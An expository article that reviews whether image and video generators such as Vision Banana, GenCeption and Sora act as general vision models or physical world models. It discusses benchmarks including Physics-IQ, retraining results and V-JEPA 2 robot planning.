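He and colleagues went further and put the full solution in the prompt. For a maze, they listed every move (down, down, right, right, right, down). They tried this on seven tasks with three models, and the improvement was limited. Another wording might still work better, as it did for Veo 3.1 on a number-sorting task. But if a model fails even when the prompt contains the solution, missing information in the original prompt is unlikely to be the main problem.

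A missing ability is the best explanation for most failures on realistic pictures with clear instructions, but the model often lacks a different ability from the one the puzzle seems to test. If a model can't show a car following a given route, it has failed to carry out a plan, which is little evidence of whether it could have found the route. A model may also have an ability but use it unreliably. Sora 2 passed 23% of the *VIPER* problems on a single attempt and 59% at least once in eight attempts.

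## Image and video generators retrained as general vision models

If prompts don't reliably bring out some of a generator's abilities, more training might. A model could then count as general because a little further training fits it to many tasks, even if it does few of them well beforehand.

A single retrained model that does many tasks, switching between them when the prompt changes, is better evidence of generality than a set of models each retrained for one task. Marigold, for example, is an image generator that researchers retrained to estimate depth. Twenty such retrained copies would show that the generator is a good starting point, but each copy would still do only one task. Both kinds of retraining differ from zero-shot ability, which requires no training on the task.

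### How Vision Banana paints its answers

Google's Vision Banana is the image generator Nano Banana Pro with some extra training. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) turn every vision task into a request for an image whose colours a simple program can decode into the answer.

The team first converted labelled images into coloured ones. Google's own models had labelled the ordinary photographs, and rendering software supplied scenes with known 3D shapes. The team then continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original data, with a very small share of these new examples mixed in. A user gives the retrained model a photograph and a prompt, such as a request to paint the skateboard pure yellow, and a program then collects the pixels that are close to yellow. To label a whole street scene, the user lists a colour for each class of object in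 the prompt, and the program assigns each pixel to the nearest listed colour. When the task is to separate objects of the same kind, the model picks the colours itself because the number of objects isn't known in advance.

Depth needs a more elaborate code, because distances have no upper limit and colours do. A distance of *d* metres first becomes a number between 0 and 1,

*u* = 1 − (1 + *d*/10)⁻².

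An object 4.1 metres away gets 0.5, one at 10 metres gets 0.75 and one at 30 metres gets 0.94. Half the range therefore goes to the nearest four metres, where precision matters most to a robot reaching for a cup. The number then picks a point on a path from black to white that runs along the edges of the cube of all possible colours. Both steps are reversible, so the program can convert each colour back into metres:

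*d* = 10((1 − *u*)^(−1/2) − 1).

### Vision Banana against specialists

The table gives the main results. Segmentation scores are out of 100, and the depth score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within about 25% of the true one.

| Task | Vision Banana | Main rival | Best listed system trained on the benchmark's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel of a street scene (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | SAM 3: 65.2 | SegMan-L: 84.2 |
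| Outline a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro: 73.4 | X-SAM: 83.8 |
| Outline an object that a question implies (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.0 | LISA: 65.0 |
| Separate all objects of one kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | OWLv2: 24.6 | SAM 3 with Llama 3.2: 61.2 |
| Depth in metres, four datasets | 92.9% | Depth Anything 3: 91.8% | – |
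| Direction of surfaces, four datasets (average error) | 18.9° | Lotus-2: 19.6° | – |

Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer", meaning that Vision Banana never trained on the benchmarks' own images. It did train on the tasks, so the results are evidence of adaptability, not of zero-shot ability in the stricter sense.

Two of Vision Banana's scores relied on Gemini, a language model. On ReasonSeg, Gemini turned each question into a plain description of the object. SAM 3 also used Gemini, so that comparison is reasonable. On SA-Co/Gold, where most queries name something that isn't in the picture, Gemini determined whether the object was there. The score on that benchmark is roughly the quality of the outlines multiplied by a measure of how accurately the system detects whether the object is present. DINO-X, a specialist detector, got 55.2 for its outlines, almost the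 same as Vision Banana's 56.0, but only 0.38 for detecting presence, against 0.84. With Gemini's 0.84, DINO-X would have scored about 46. Nearly all of Vision Banana's lead on this benchmark could therefore come from Gemini, and Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that older models would benefit from the same help.

The depth result is more impressive, because Vision Banana learned depth only from synthetic scenes and receives no information about the camera. Its performance is still uneven across datasets. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes not included in the four-dataset average, it scored 64.3%, while the specialist model UniK3D scored 84.0%.

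Vision Banana also seems to have kept its ability to generate images. Human raters preferred its output to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time for images generated from text and 47.8% of the time for edits of existing images, both close to the 50% that would mean no difference. This matters for generality because a model that lost its ability to generate images while learning to measure depth would still be specialized.

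### How GenCeption analyses a video in one pass

Vision Banana handles still images, while GenCeption handles video. Wang and colleagues made GenCeption from the open video generator Wan 2.1. It is much faster than Wan 2.1 because it runs the main network once instead of 50 times.

The network receives the latents of the video it has to analyse instead of noise, with *t* set to 0, and a prompt that names the task. Wan 2.1 learned to predict the velocity, ε − *x*₀, so Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of its output. This brings the output closer to the latents of a real video and makes training faster. The decoder then turns the result into a video, for example one in which shade indicates distance. All the tasks with picture-like answers use the same training objective, the squared difference between the output and the latents of the correct answer.

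Some outputs are not naturally images. The team represented camera movement as an image whose centre encodes the camera's position and whose border encodes its viewing directions. For human body joints, they gave the network one extra input token per frame and added a small network that reads coordinates from that token.

GenCeption's training footage is mostly synthetic and includes 7,500 clips of computer-generated people, but the model also works on real footage and, in the examples Wang and colleagues show, on animals and robots.

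### One joint model or several separate ones

Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of GenCeption for single tasks and one joint model. Lower numbers are better in every row of this table except the one for described objects.

| Test | Separate versions | Joint model | Leading specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, Sintel | 0.130 | 0.156 | VGGT-Ω: 0.145 |
| Depth error, KITTI | 0.048 | 0.048 | VGGT-Ω: 0.041 |
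| Depth error, ETH3D | 0.037 | 0.044 | VGGT-Ω: 0.016 |
| Surface direction, Sintel | 29.7° | 29.3° | Lotus-2: 30.3° |
| Camera position error, Sintel | 0.050 | 0.062 | VGGT-Ω: 0.057 |
| Separating foreground, VideoMatte | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | RVM: 0.0010 |
| Outlining described objects, MeViS | 70.0 | 69.0 | ReferEverything: 60.3 |
| 3D body joints, EMDB | 71.8 mm | – | GVHMR: 72.6 mm |

The joint model is competitive, but combining the tasks hurts performance. On Sintel, the separate versions beat VGGT-Ω on both depth and camera position, while the joint model loses to it on both. The clearest failure came from adding body joints to the combined training, which severely damaged performance on that task and harmed others, possibly because the new tokens disturbed what the network had already learned. The large lead on MeViS also deserves less weight, because Wang and colleagues list MeViS among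 their training data for that task, although they also write that they used none of the benchmarks' training sets.

The GenCeption paper claims that its model performs comparably to leading depth models with 7 to 500 times less training data. GenCeption's depth version was trained on 1.23 million frames, compared with about 86 million for D4RT and about 600 million for VGGT-Ω. These counts give a somewhat different range, roughly 70 to 490 times less data. Average depth error was 0.071 for GenCeption, 0.082 for D4RT and 0.067 for VGGT-Ω.

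These counts exclude all the video used to pretrain Wan 2.1, so they measure the data needed to adapt the generator, not to train the whole model. (D4RT and VGGT-Ω also build on pretrained networks.) The GenCeption in this comparison is also much larger, with 14 billion parameters, while the other two models have about 1 billion each. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of GenCeption had an error of 0.094, worse than either. GenCeption is a good choice when depth labels are scarce and computing is plentiful, which is a narrower advantage than "500 times less data" suggests.

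When Wang and colleagues started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the model learned almost nothing. They also compared video generation with other pretraining methods, fine-tuning each model on the same 7,500 clips. The 1.3-billion-parameter Wan had an average depth error of 0.122, against 0.154 for VideoMAE V2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, and 0.281 for V-JEPA, which predicts abstract features of the hidden parts. They take this as suggestive evidence that learning to generate is what matters. But the models also differed in pretraining data and, in V-JEPA's case, substantially in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generation.

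### Two projects called Open Vision Banana

Google has not released Vision Banana's weights or data. In November 2026 two independent teams published attempts to reproduce it with open generators, and both chose the name Open Vision Banana.

*Open Vision Banana V* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) retrained the entire main network of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 Klein. *Open Vision Banana* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) froze the 7-billion-parameter network of Qwen-Image-2.1 and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that all the tasks share. The table uses the 9-billion-parameter model from *Open Vision Banana V* that never trained on the benchmarks' data, and two snapshots from a single *Open Vision Banana* training run.

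| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Jadon and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, early | Lin and colleagues, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 69.9 | 65.6 in one pass, 73.9 in 20 | 35.5 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCOg | 73.8 | 57.4 | 51.8 | 48.1 |
| ReasonSeg, questions rewritten | 79.3 | 67.1 | – | – |
| ReasonSeg, original questions | – | – | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| NYUv2 depth in metres | 94.8% | – | 40.7% | 49.7% |
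| NYUv2 depth, after correcting the scale | – | 97.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |

The only open result above Vision Banana's comes from running the model 20 times on each image. Each run assigns different colours to the classes, and the runs then vote on every pixel. This works because the model often outlines a region correctly and paints it the wrong colour. When Jadon and colleagues gave each region its correct label, the single-pass score rose from 65.4 to 85.9. (That correction is generous, since it also rewards a model for breaking a scene into small pieces.)

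The Lin team's model has a similar problem with distance. It gets the shape of a room about right but not its size, and different starting noise gives different sizes for the same photograph. Multiplying each depth map by a single number, chosen using the correct depths, raises the late snapshot's score from 49.7% to 92.6%. Depth maps without a reliable scale can still be used to blur the background of a portrait, but relying on them to park a car would be dangerous.

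The tasks also competed, with depth improving between the two snapshots while all three segmentation scores fell. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of several snapshots in six combinations, but each did worse than the early snapshot on at least one benchmark. In a separate experiment, retraining the whole network instead of an adapter lowered the RefCOCOg score from 49.8 to 24.1. With FLUX.2 Klein, however, Jadon and colleagues found that retraining the whole network gave the best or second-best result on everything except image editing. The competition between tasks may therefore depend on the generator and the training settings rather than on a fixed limit to how many tasks one network can handle.

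Jadon and colleagues also tested whether their models could still make pictures. The models mostly kept their ability to edit images, but on a scale from 0 to 1, scores for following a written description fell by about 0.03 for the larger model and 0.05 for the smaller one. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether the base model already had the ability

Gabeur and colleagues infer that Nano Banana Pro could already understand images and that the extra training only had to bring out this ability. If they are right, much of Vision Banana's breadth comes from Nano Banana Pro.

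*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested this directly by giving untuned generators the same kinds of task. Nano Banana Pro alone scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg, not far below the 79.3 that Vision Banana scored with Gemini's help. So most of the ability to outline objects does seem to come from the base model. Nano Banana Pro was much weaker at estimating depth, with an average error on NYUv2 of 12.3% even after a correction for scale, against 8.1% for Vision Banana without one. None of the untuned generators could reliably show which way surfaces face.

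*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, 2026) reports a very different result on that last task. An untuned open editor, FireRed-Image-Edit, had an average error of 17.7° on NYUv2, almost the same as Vision Banana's 17.8°. Jadon and colleagues note that the study calibrated the colour axes before scoring, which may explain part of the disagreement. An editor could capture a room's geometry well and still fail a test that requires a particular colour for each direction. Some editors may also have been trained on the task. Di and colleagues note that the training data for Qwen-Image-Edit, the best untuned model in their depth tests, included depth examples.

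The open projects show how much the base model matters. The smaller FLUX.2 Klein scored 18.5 on the original ReasonSeg questions before retraining and 41.2 after, still far below Nano Banana Pro's score without retraining. Jadon and colleagues conclude that their main limitation is weak base models.

Nano Banana Pro and Wan 2.1 are therefore best described as adaptable foundation models, with the breadth and the benchmark scores credited to their retrained versions, Vision Banana and GenCeption. The retraining is not trivial, since one run of the larger Open Vision Banana from Jadon and colleagues took about 79 hours on 32 high-end processors.

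### General ability or a broad specialism

A model can adapt to many vision tasks without being generally capable. Depth Anything 3 and VGGT-Ω build on versions of DINO, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images, and Jadon and colleagues used DINOv3's features to find objects and to match points between pictures. DINO is evidently adaptable, but it can't follow a written instruction or make a picture, and hardly anyone would call it generally capable.

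Vision Banana has a better claim than DINO to being a generally capable system, because it uses one set of weights for all its tasks, takes a prompt to select the task, and can still generate images. Its tasks are also distinct in practice, since Depth Anything can't outline a described object and Segment Anything can't measure distance. Vision Banana's tasks are therefore more varied than Whisper's, even though Whisper handles many languages.

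Some evidence also suggests that generators handle unfamiliar images better than specialists do. When Di and colleagues tested systems on outlining objects in manga drawings, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9 and the best specialist scored 18.0. Specialists are still much faster. Depth Anything V2, a specialist, processed 828 images a minute, while the generator Qwen-Image-Edit processed 1.5 on the same kind of processor.

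But Vision Banana's extra training taught it to do little more than say what is where in a single photograph. When a task needed reasoning about a question, Gemini did that part. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, argue that pictures alone can't cover even all of computer vision, because some answers, such as the words on a sign, are naturally text. They retrained a unified multimodal model called Bagel to make SenseNova-Vision, which can answer in text, pictures or both. It does most of what Vision Banana does, and also reads text in images, finds buttons on a screen and works out camera positions. It scored higher than Vision Banana on Cityscapes (71.2) and much lower on ReasonSeg (63.2). The retraining slightly reduced its broader understanding of images, from 83.3 to 79.0 on one test.

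Vision Banana can fairly be called a "general-purpose vision model", and so can GenCeption, with more reservations because of the body joints. Dropping the word "vision" would be misleading. A company that needs to measure rooms, outline products and edit photographs could replace several tools with Vision Banana, but would still need another model to write product descriptions.

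## Whether a video generator is a model of the physical world

Some developers claim that video generators learn how the physical world behaves. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first Sora, called scaling up these models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". A model that could simulate the physical world would have a much stronger claim to being generally capable, because most physical tasks involve predicting what will happen next.

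### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes. Three definitions matter here.

On the loosest definition, a world model is anything that can continue a scene realistically. Such a model represents *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the frame at time *t*. OpenAI's evidence for calling Sora a simulator was of this kind. In Sora's videos, people and objects often persisted after leaving the frame, and a burger kept its bite marks. OpenAI attributed these abilities purely to scale but conceded that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, uses a stricter definition that requires the simulation to follow physical laws.

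A model that predicts the effects of actions represents *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is an action. In reinforcement learning, an agent can practise inside such a model before acting in the real world. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that ordinary video generators, which receive no actions, work very differently.

The video company Runway's definition falls somewhere between these two. Its *Introducing General World Models* (2023) describes a world model as an AI system that forms its own internal picture of an environment and predicts from it what will happen there next. It counts the company's Gen-2 video generator as a very early and limited example, but lists navigating and interacting with an environment among the unsolved problems.

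*Keeping an abstract state that is useful for control.* This is the definition closest to the views of Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The model converts what it observes into a compact state *s*ₜ and predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

It never has to draw the next frame, so realistic footage is neither necessary nor sufficient.

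Video generators clearly meet the loosest definition of a model of the physical world, but as people ordinarily use them, they don't meet the one that requires actions. Experiments have to test whether they follow physical laws or keep a consistent internal state.

### The argument that prediction requires physics

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe the main argument for thinking that video generators learn physics. To predict the next frame, proponents say, a model has to know how objects move, that things fall down, and how juice changes the colour of water. With a further step from physics to generality, the argument is:

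1. Video generators predict video well.
2. A model can predict video well only if it has learned the laws of physics.
3. A model that has learned the laws of physics is generally capable.

Motamed and colleagues also give the main counterargument, which is that a model trained only on video can't intervene in the world, so it has trouble telling causes from correlations. A child, by contrast, can push a toy to see what happens.

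The argument also oversimplifies training, because most current generators don't work frame by frame, and the caption may already describe what happens. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* notes that an apple in a generated video may fall because of the scene's dynamics or because the prompt described the fall.

Impressive clips are not enough to show that a video generator models the physical world. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs are consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum, but nobody can reliably check conservation of momentum by eye.

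### Predicting filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues filmed real experiments and compared the footage with continuations generated by video models. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, including a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model gets either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also get a written description of the scene.

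A program then finds where the picture changed in the real and generated clips, and measures how well those areas match in place, timing and amount of movement. It also compares the pixels directly. Since two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, a score of 100 means the generated clip matches the real one as closely as a second real take does.

The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. The first Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora and 77.3% for VideoPoet, where guessing would give 50%. Sora lost some marks for cutting to new shots, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than bad physics. The correlation between realism and physics scores was not significant, but with only eight models,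 it would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant.

Those models are now obsolete, and the benchmark had flaws. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. On their corrected version, with improved prompts, Grok Imagine Video scored highest of six newer models, at 34.8, and Sora 2 scored 26.5. The highest score they knew of on the original version was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate world model to guide a video generator.

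Sora 2's scores also changed greatly over time. On the original benchmark and prompts, it scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the April score to 25.3. OpenAI may have changed the service between runs, so a score for "Sora 2" is hard to interpret without knowing the date and prompts.

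The correction doesn't remove another drawback of comparing a generated clip with a film. The clip can obey every law of physics and still score lower because its ball rolled slightly faster than the one in the film.

### Measuring physical laws directly

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* by checking whether each clip obeys a physical law. In October they published results for eight models, each of which generated four clips for each of 40 experiments.

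Their software tracks the objects and tests relationships that don't depend on the scale of the picture or the speed of playback. A projectile launched at 45°, for example, should rise a quarter as high as it travels. For two pendulums with lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂ and periods *T*₁ and *T*₂, the relative error is

*e* = (*T*₁/*T*₂)² / (*L*₁/*L*₂) − 1,

and this part of the score is 1/(1 + |*e*|/0.2). An error of 20% therefore earns half marks.

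An AI judge separately rates whether the required objects and events stay visible and continuous. This consistency rating makes up 15% of the total score and the physics measurements make up 85%, but the physics measurements count only if the consistency rating is at least 80 out of 100. The table shows selected results.

| Experiment | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
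| Connected vessels | Liquid settles at one level | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 |
| Light hitting a mirror | It reflects at an equal angle | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice melts | The water level stays the same | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A ball falls from rest | Distance grows with the square of time | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Balls of equal mass collide | Momentum is conserved | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 |
| Floating ice with a stone in it melts | The water level falls | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
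| Average of all 40 | | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 |

Seedance 2.5 came first overall. The falling-ball experiment is the most informative because every clip passed the consistency check. According to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), the models averaged 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics on this experiment. In the examples from Seedance and Wan, the ball fell at a nearly constant speed. A real ball accelerates, covering only a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time it takes to fall.

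Some of the zeros came from clips that contained no result to measure. MiniMax H3, for example, scored zero on the melting ice because its ice didn't melt. The study also included no video models from Google or OpenAI, so the top models on Arena's leaderboard may do better.

Wan 2.2's results before and after retraining on VBVR's puzzles suggest that such training doesn't improve a model's physics much overall. The retrained version averaged 37.8, only two points more than the original. Its score rose from zero to 95.8 on reflection but fell from 85.7 to zero on a bouncing ball. With four clips per experiment, some of these differences could be chance.

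The claim that video generators predict well is therefore true of some phenomena and false of others, including one of the simplest in physics.

### Copying the closest example

A model may predict well without having learned a physical law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this by training video models on a simulated two-dimensional world, in which simple geometric shapes obeyed a few laws of mechanics, such as inertia. They controlled everything the models saw in training. They tested the models on familiar conditions, on new combinations of familiar elements, and on conditions outside the range of the training data.

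The models generalised perfectly within familiar conditions, and scaling them up improved their results on new combinations, but they failed outside the training range. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general rule.

Good results on familiar conditions can be misleading. Suppose the training clips show balls moving at speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second, in steps of 0.1. Within that range, a model that copied the closest clip would never be wrong by more than 0.05 metres per second, and it could easily appear to understand inertia. But if the ball started at 6 metres per second, the model would slow it to 4.

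The models gave most weight to colour when selecting examples to imitate, followed by size, velocity and then shape. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares would tend to treat a blue ball as a blue square. The laws of mechanics depend on velocity but not on colour, so this ordering is good evidence that these models had not learned them.

This result undermines the premise that a model must learn physics to predict well, at least when the test resembles the training data. It doesn't show that large commercial models work the same way, since they train on much more varied footage.

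### Why realistic footage can be physically wrong

The training objective is probably part of the explanation. A ball 40 pixels wide covers about 0.14% of a 1280 by 720 frame, so misplacing it adds little to the average error, while wrong lighting affects the whole picture.

People are also poor at spotting physical errors, so a model can satisfy most viewers without getting the physics right. When Gao and colleagues had people rate generated clips for physical correctness, two raters ordered a pair of clips the same way only 57% of the time, counting ties. The measuring software's scores matched people's ratings 52% of the time.

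Each frame of a clip can also look realistic even when the sequence is physically impossible. In one Physics-IQ scenario, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In the clip Runway Gen 3 generated, a candle appears from nowhere as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

The prompt can also override physics. *Motion Without State* (2026) tests nine models on scenes in which a ball moves across a board with deflectors and a tray to catch it. Seven models kept the deflectors intact, and for six of those, the ball reached the tray in 98% to 100% of clips when the prompt named the tray. When a simulator continued the ball's motion after it hit the deflector, the ball reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often. When the models were given a neutral prompt instead, their clips showed the ball reaching the tray 33 to 96 points less often.

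The prompt largely determined the outcome here, which is the apple problem in measurable form. That is useful in a tool for making footage, because a director who asks for the ball to land in the tray wants it to land there, but it is a serious fault in a model meant to predict whether it will.

### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun thinks the training method itself is wrong. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report on his talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026, says in its headline that he regards "predicting pixels" as a false problem. Most visual detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant to decisions, so a model that must predict it all wastes much of its computation. His alternative is V-JEPA, which *A Survey* (2025) describes as learning abstract representations.

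Predicting latents instead of raw pixels only partly answers the objection, because the latents still have to describe the leaves.

The evidence on whether abstract prediction works better is mixed. The method that scored 62.6 on Physics-IQ used a world model that works with abstract representations to improve a generator's physics, which supports LeCun's view. But V-JEPA did much worse than a video generator on depth in Wang and colleagues' comparison. That comparison was imperfect, and estimating depth is a different task from predicting motion.

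A generator might also develop an abstract internal state without being designed to. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) suggests in its subtitle that video models sometimes "know more than they show". Studies of this kind train a small program, called a probe, to read physical properties from a network's internal activity. They find that these probes do better than probes given only the model's inputs or outputs.

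*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that this comparison can mislead. At each denoising step, a diffusion model uses the internal activity being probed to estimate the finished result, so both may contain the same information, even if it is easier to read in one. Ghorbani tested models that generate human movement, for which software can calculate the physics exactly. When all the probes were tuned equally well, adding the internal activity to the estimate improved predictions about balance and flight by at most 0.01. One model's internal activity added about 0.08 early in denoising, but the advantage faded. These were not video models, so video generators may still have hidden physical knowledge, but a successful probe is weak evidence of it.

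### What a proponent of scaling can reply

None of these results shows that larger video models will fail, and Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics. On the original Physics-IQ, Sora 2 scored more than four times as high in an October 2025 run as the first Sora had. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says that when a basketball player missed a shot in earlier models, the ball might teleport to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard.

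A proponent can also argue that the failures Kang and colleagues found matter less for a model trained on a large share of the world's video. Few everyday situations would be far outside its training data, and most new ones would be combinations of familiar elements, which scale did help with in their experiments.

But size alone doesn't reliably help. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) tests gravity with two objects that start falling at the same moment. An object dropped from height *h* lands after √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the strength of gravity, so the ratio of two landing times is

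*t*₁/*t*₂ = √(*h*₁/*h*₂).

An object dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to fall, whatever the picture's scale or playback speed. Most models generated videos that broke this rule. The larger versions of Wan and Cosmos also generated slower motion than the smaller ones.

Further training on 100 examples partly corrected how Wan depicts gravity, and the improvement carried over to new scenes. *PhysRVG* (2026) likewise reports that a video model trained by reinforcement learning on simple pendulums could handle setups it had not trained on. These results are encouraging for adapting models with little extra training, but they are weaker evidence for scaling, because in both cases researchers chose a physical phenomenon and trained the model on it.

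More data will probably make errors rarer, whether models learn physical laws or just have closer examples to copy. It's hard to distinguish these with tests on everyday scenes, so the better test is whether large models stay accurate under conditions their training footage doesn't cover. Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models. *World Models* (2026), another survey, leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from passively watching video or has to interact with the world.

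### From physics to general capability

A video generator that learned the laws of physics would not necessarily be generally capable. To check their measuring software, Gao and colleagues animated all 40 experiments by calculating each object's movement from the relevant equations. These simple animations scored 97.5 out of 100 for physics, far above any video generator's total, but nobody would call the programs that drew them generally capable.

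Video generators are more general than those programs because one model attempts all 40 experiments from a picture and a prompt, and can also make a commercial. More accurate physics would make them more general still, since they would perform better in a wide range of physical situations, but it would not help them with tasks such as judging whether a contract is valid.

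## World models that respond to actions

An action-conditioned world model predicts what would follow from an action, so a robot can use it to compare several actions without carrying them out. A program can predict further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model with another action.

### How V-JEPA 2 plans a movement

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a world model for a robot arm in two stages. The model predicts abstract features instead of pixels, an approach preferred by LeCun, who is a co-author. An encoder first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip. The team then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. This network learned to predict the features of the next frame from the earlier frames, the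 position of the robot's hand, and an action. Each action is a list of seven numbers: three for the hand's change in position, three for its change in orientation and one for the gripper.

The combined model, V-JEPA 2-AC, can't choose an action by itself, so the team added a planner. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result. Let *z* be the features of the current view, *s* the state of the hand, *z*_goal the features of the photograph, and *P* the model's prediction after a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

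*E*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) = ‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T; *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁,

which is the total absolute difference between the imagined features and the desired ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw several hundred random action sequences.
2. Run the model on each sequence and calculate *E*.
3. Keep the best sequences and draw a new batch similar to them.
4. After ten rounds, carry out the first action of the winning sequence, take a new picture and start again.

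The new picture lets the robot recover from the model's errors. In one test, the correct move was about 10 cm to one side, but *E* was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. A robot that committed to a long plan would stop short, but one that takes a new picture after each move can cover the remaining distance.

The team tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the robot training data. The table compares its average success rates with those of Octo, a model that outputs actions without predicting their results.

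| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. For example, the robot reportedly did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though picking up a cup requires grasping it.

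Assran and colleagues also put a video generator, Nvidia's Cosmos, in the same kind of planner after training it on the same robot dataset. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and failed every pick-and-place trial. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many candidate actions, which works out to about 0.002 seconds per candidate, compared with 0.3 for Cosmos. The difference in speed is good evidence for LeCun's view that drawing every frame wastes computation. The failed trials are weaker evidence that Cosmos predicts less accurately, because its planner had fewer candidates to choose from.

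People still did a lot of the work. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

### Environments, actions and goals

A world model can be general in the environments it simulates, the kinds of action it accepts, or the goals it achieves. People easily confuse these kinds of generality, but a model can have one without the others.

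| System | Environments | Actions | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, from Google | Almost any scene a user can describe | Mainly moving and looking around | None: the user decides where to go |
| GAIA-3, from the driving company Wayve | Roads and traffic | Driving | None: separate software drives |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with its planner | Tabletops | Movements of one type of robot arm | Simple ones that a photograph can show |

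Genie 3 simulates by far the widest range of environments of the three, but it doesn't pursue goals in them. V-JEPA 2-AC covers a very small range, but it is the only one with a planner that uses predictions to achieve goals.

A world model trained on one kind of action, such as steering a car, usually can't accept another, such as pressing a key to walk forward or closing a gripper. A simulator that could show any kitchen would still be no use to a robot if it couldn't take the robot's movements as input.

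### Testing robots inside Veo

Google DeepMind's robotics team turned Veo 2, an ordinary video generator, into a simulator for robots by fine-tuning it on a large set of robot recordings (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images that should follow. The robot has four cameras, so the team tiled their views into one picture to keep them consistent.

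The simulator is meant for testing *policies*, the control software that chooses a robot's movements. The policy receives the generated images and chooses the robot's next movements, the simulator generates the result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. The simulator is therefore much more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how often one will succeed.

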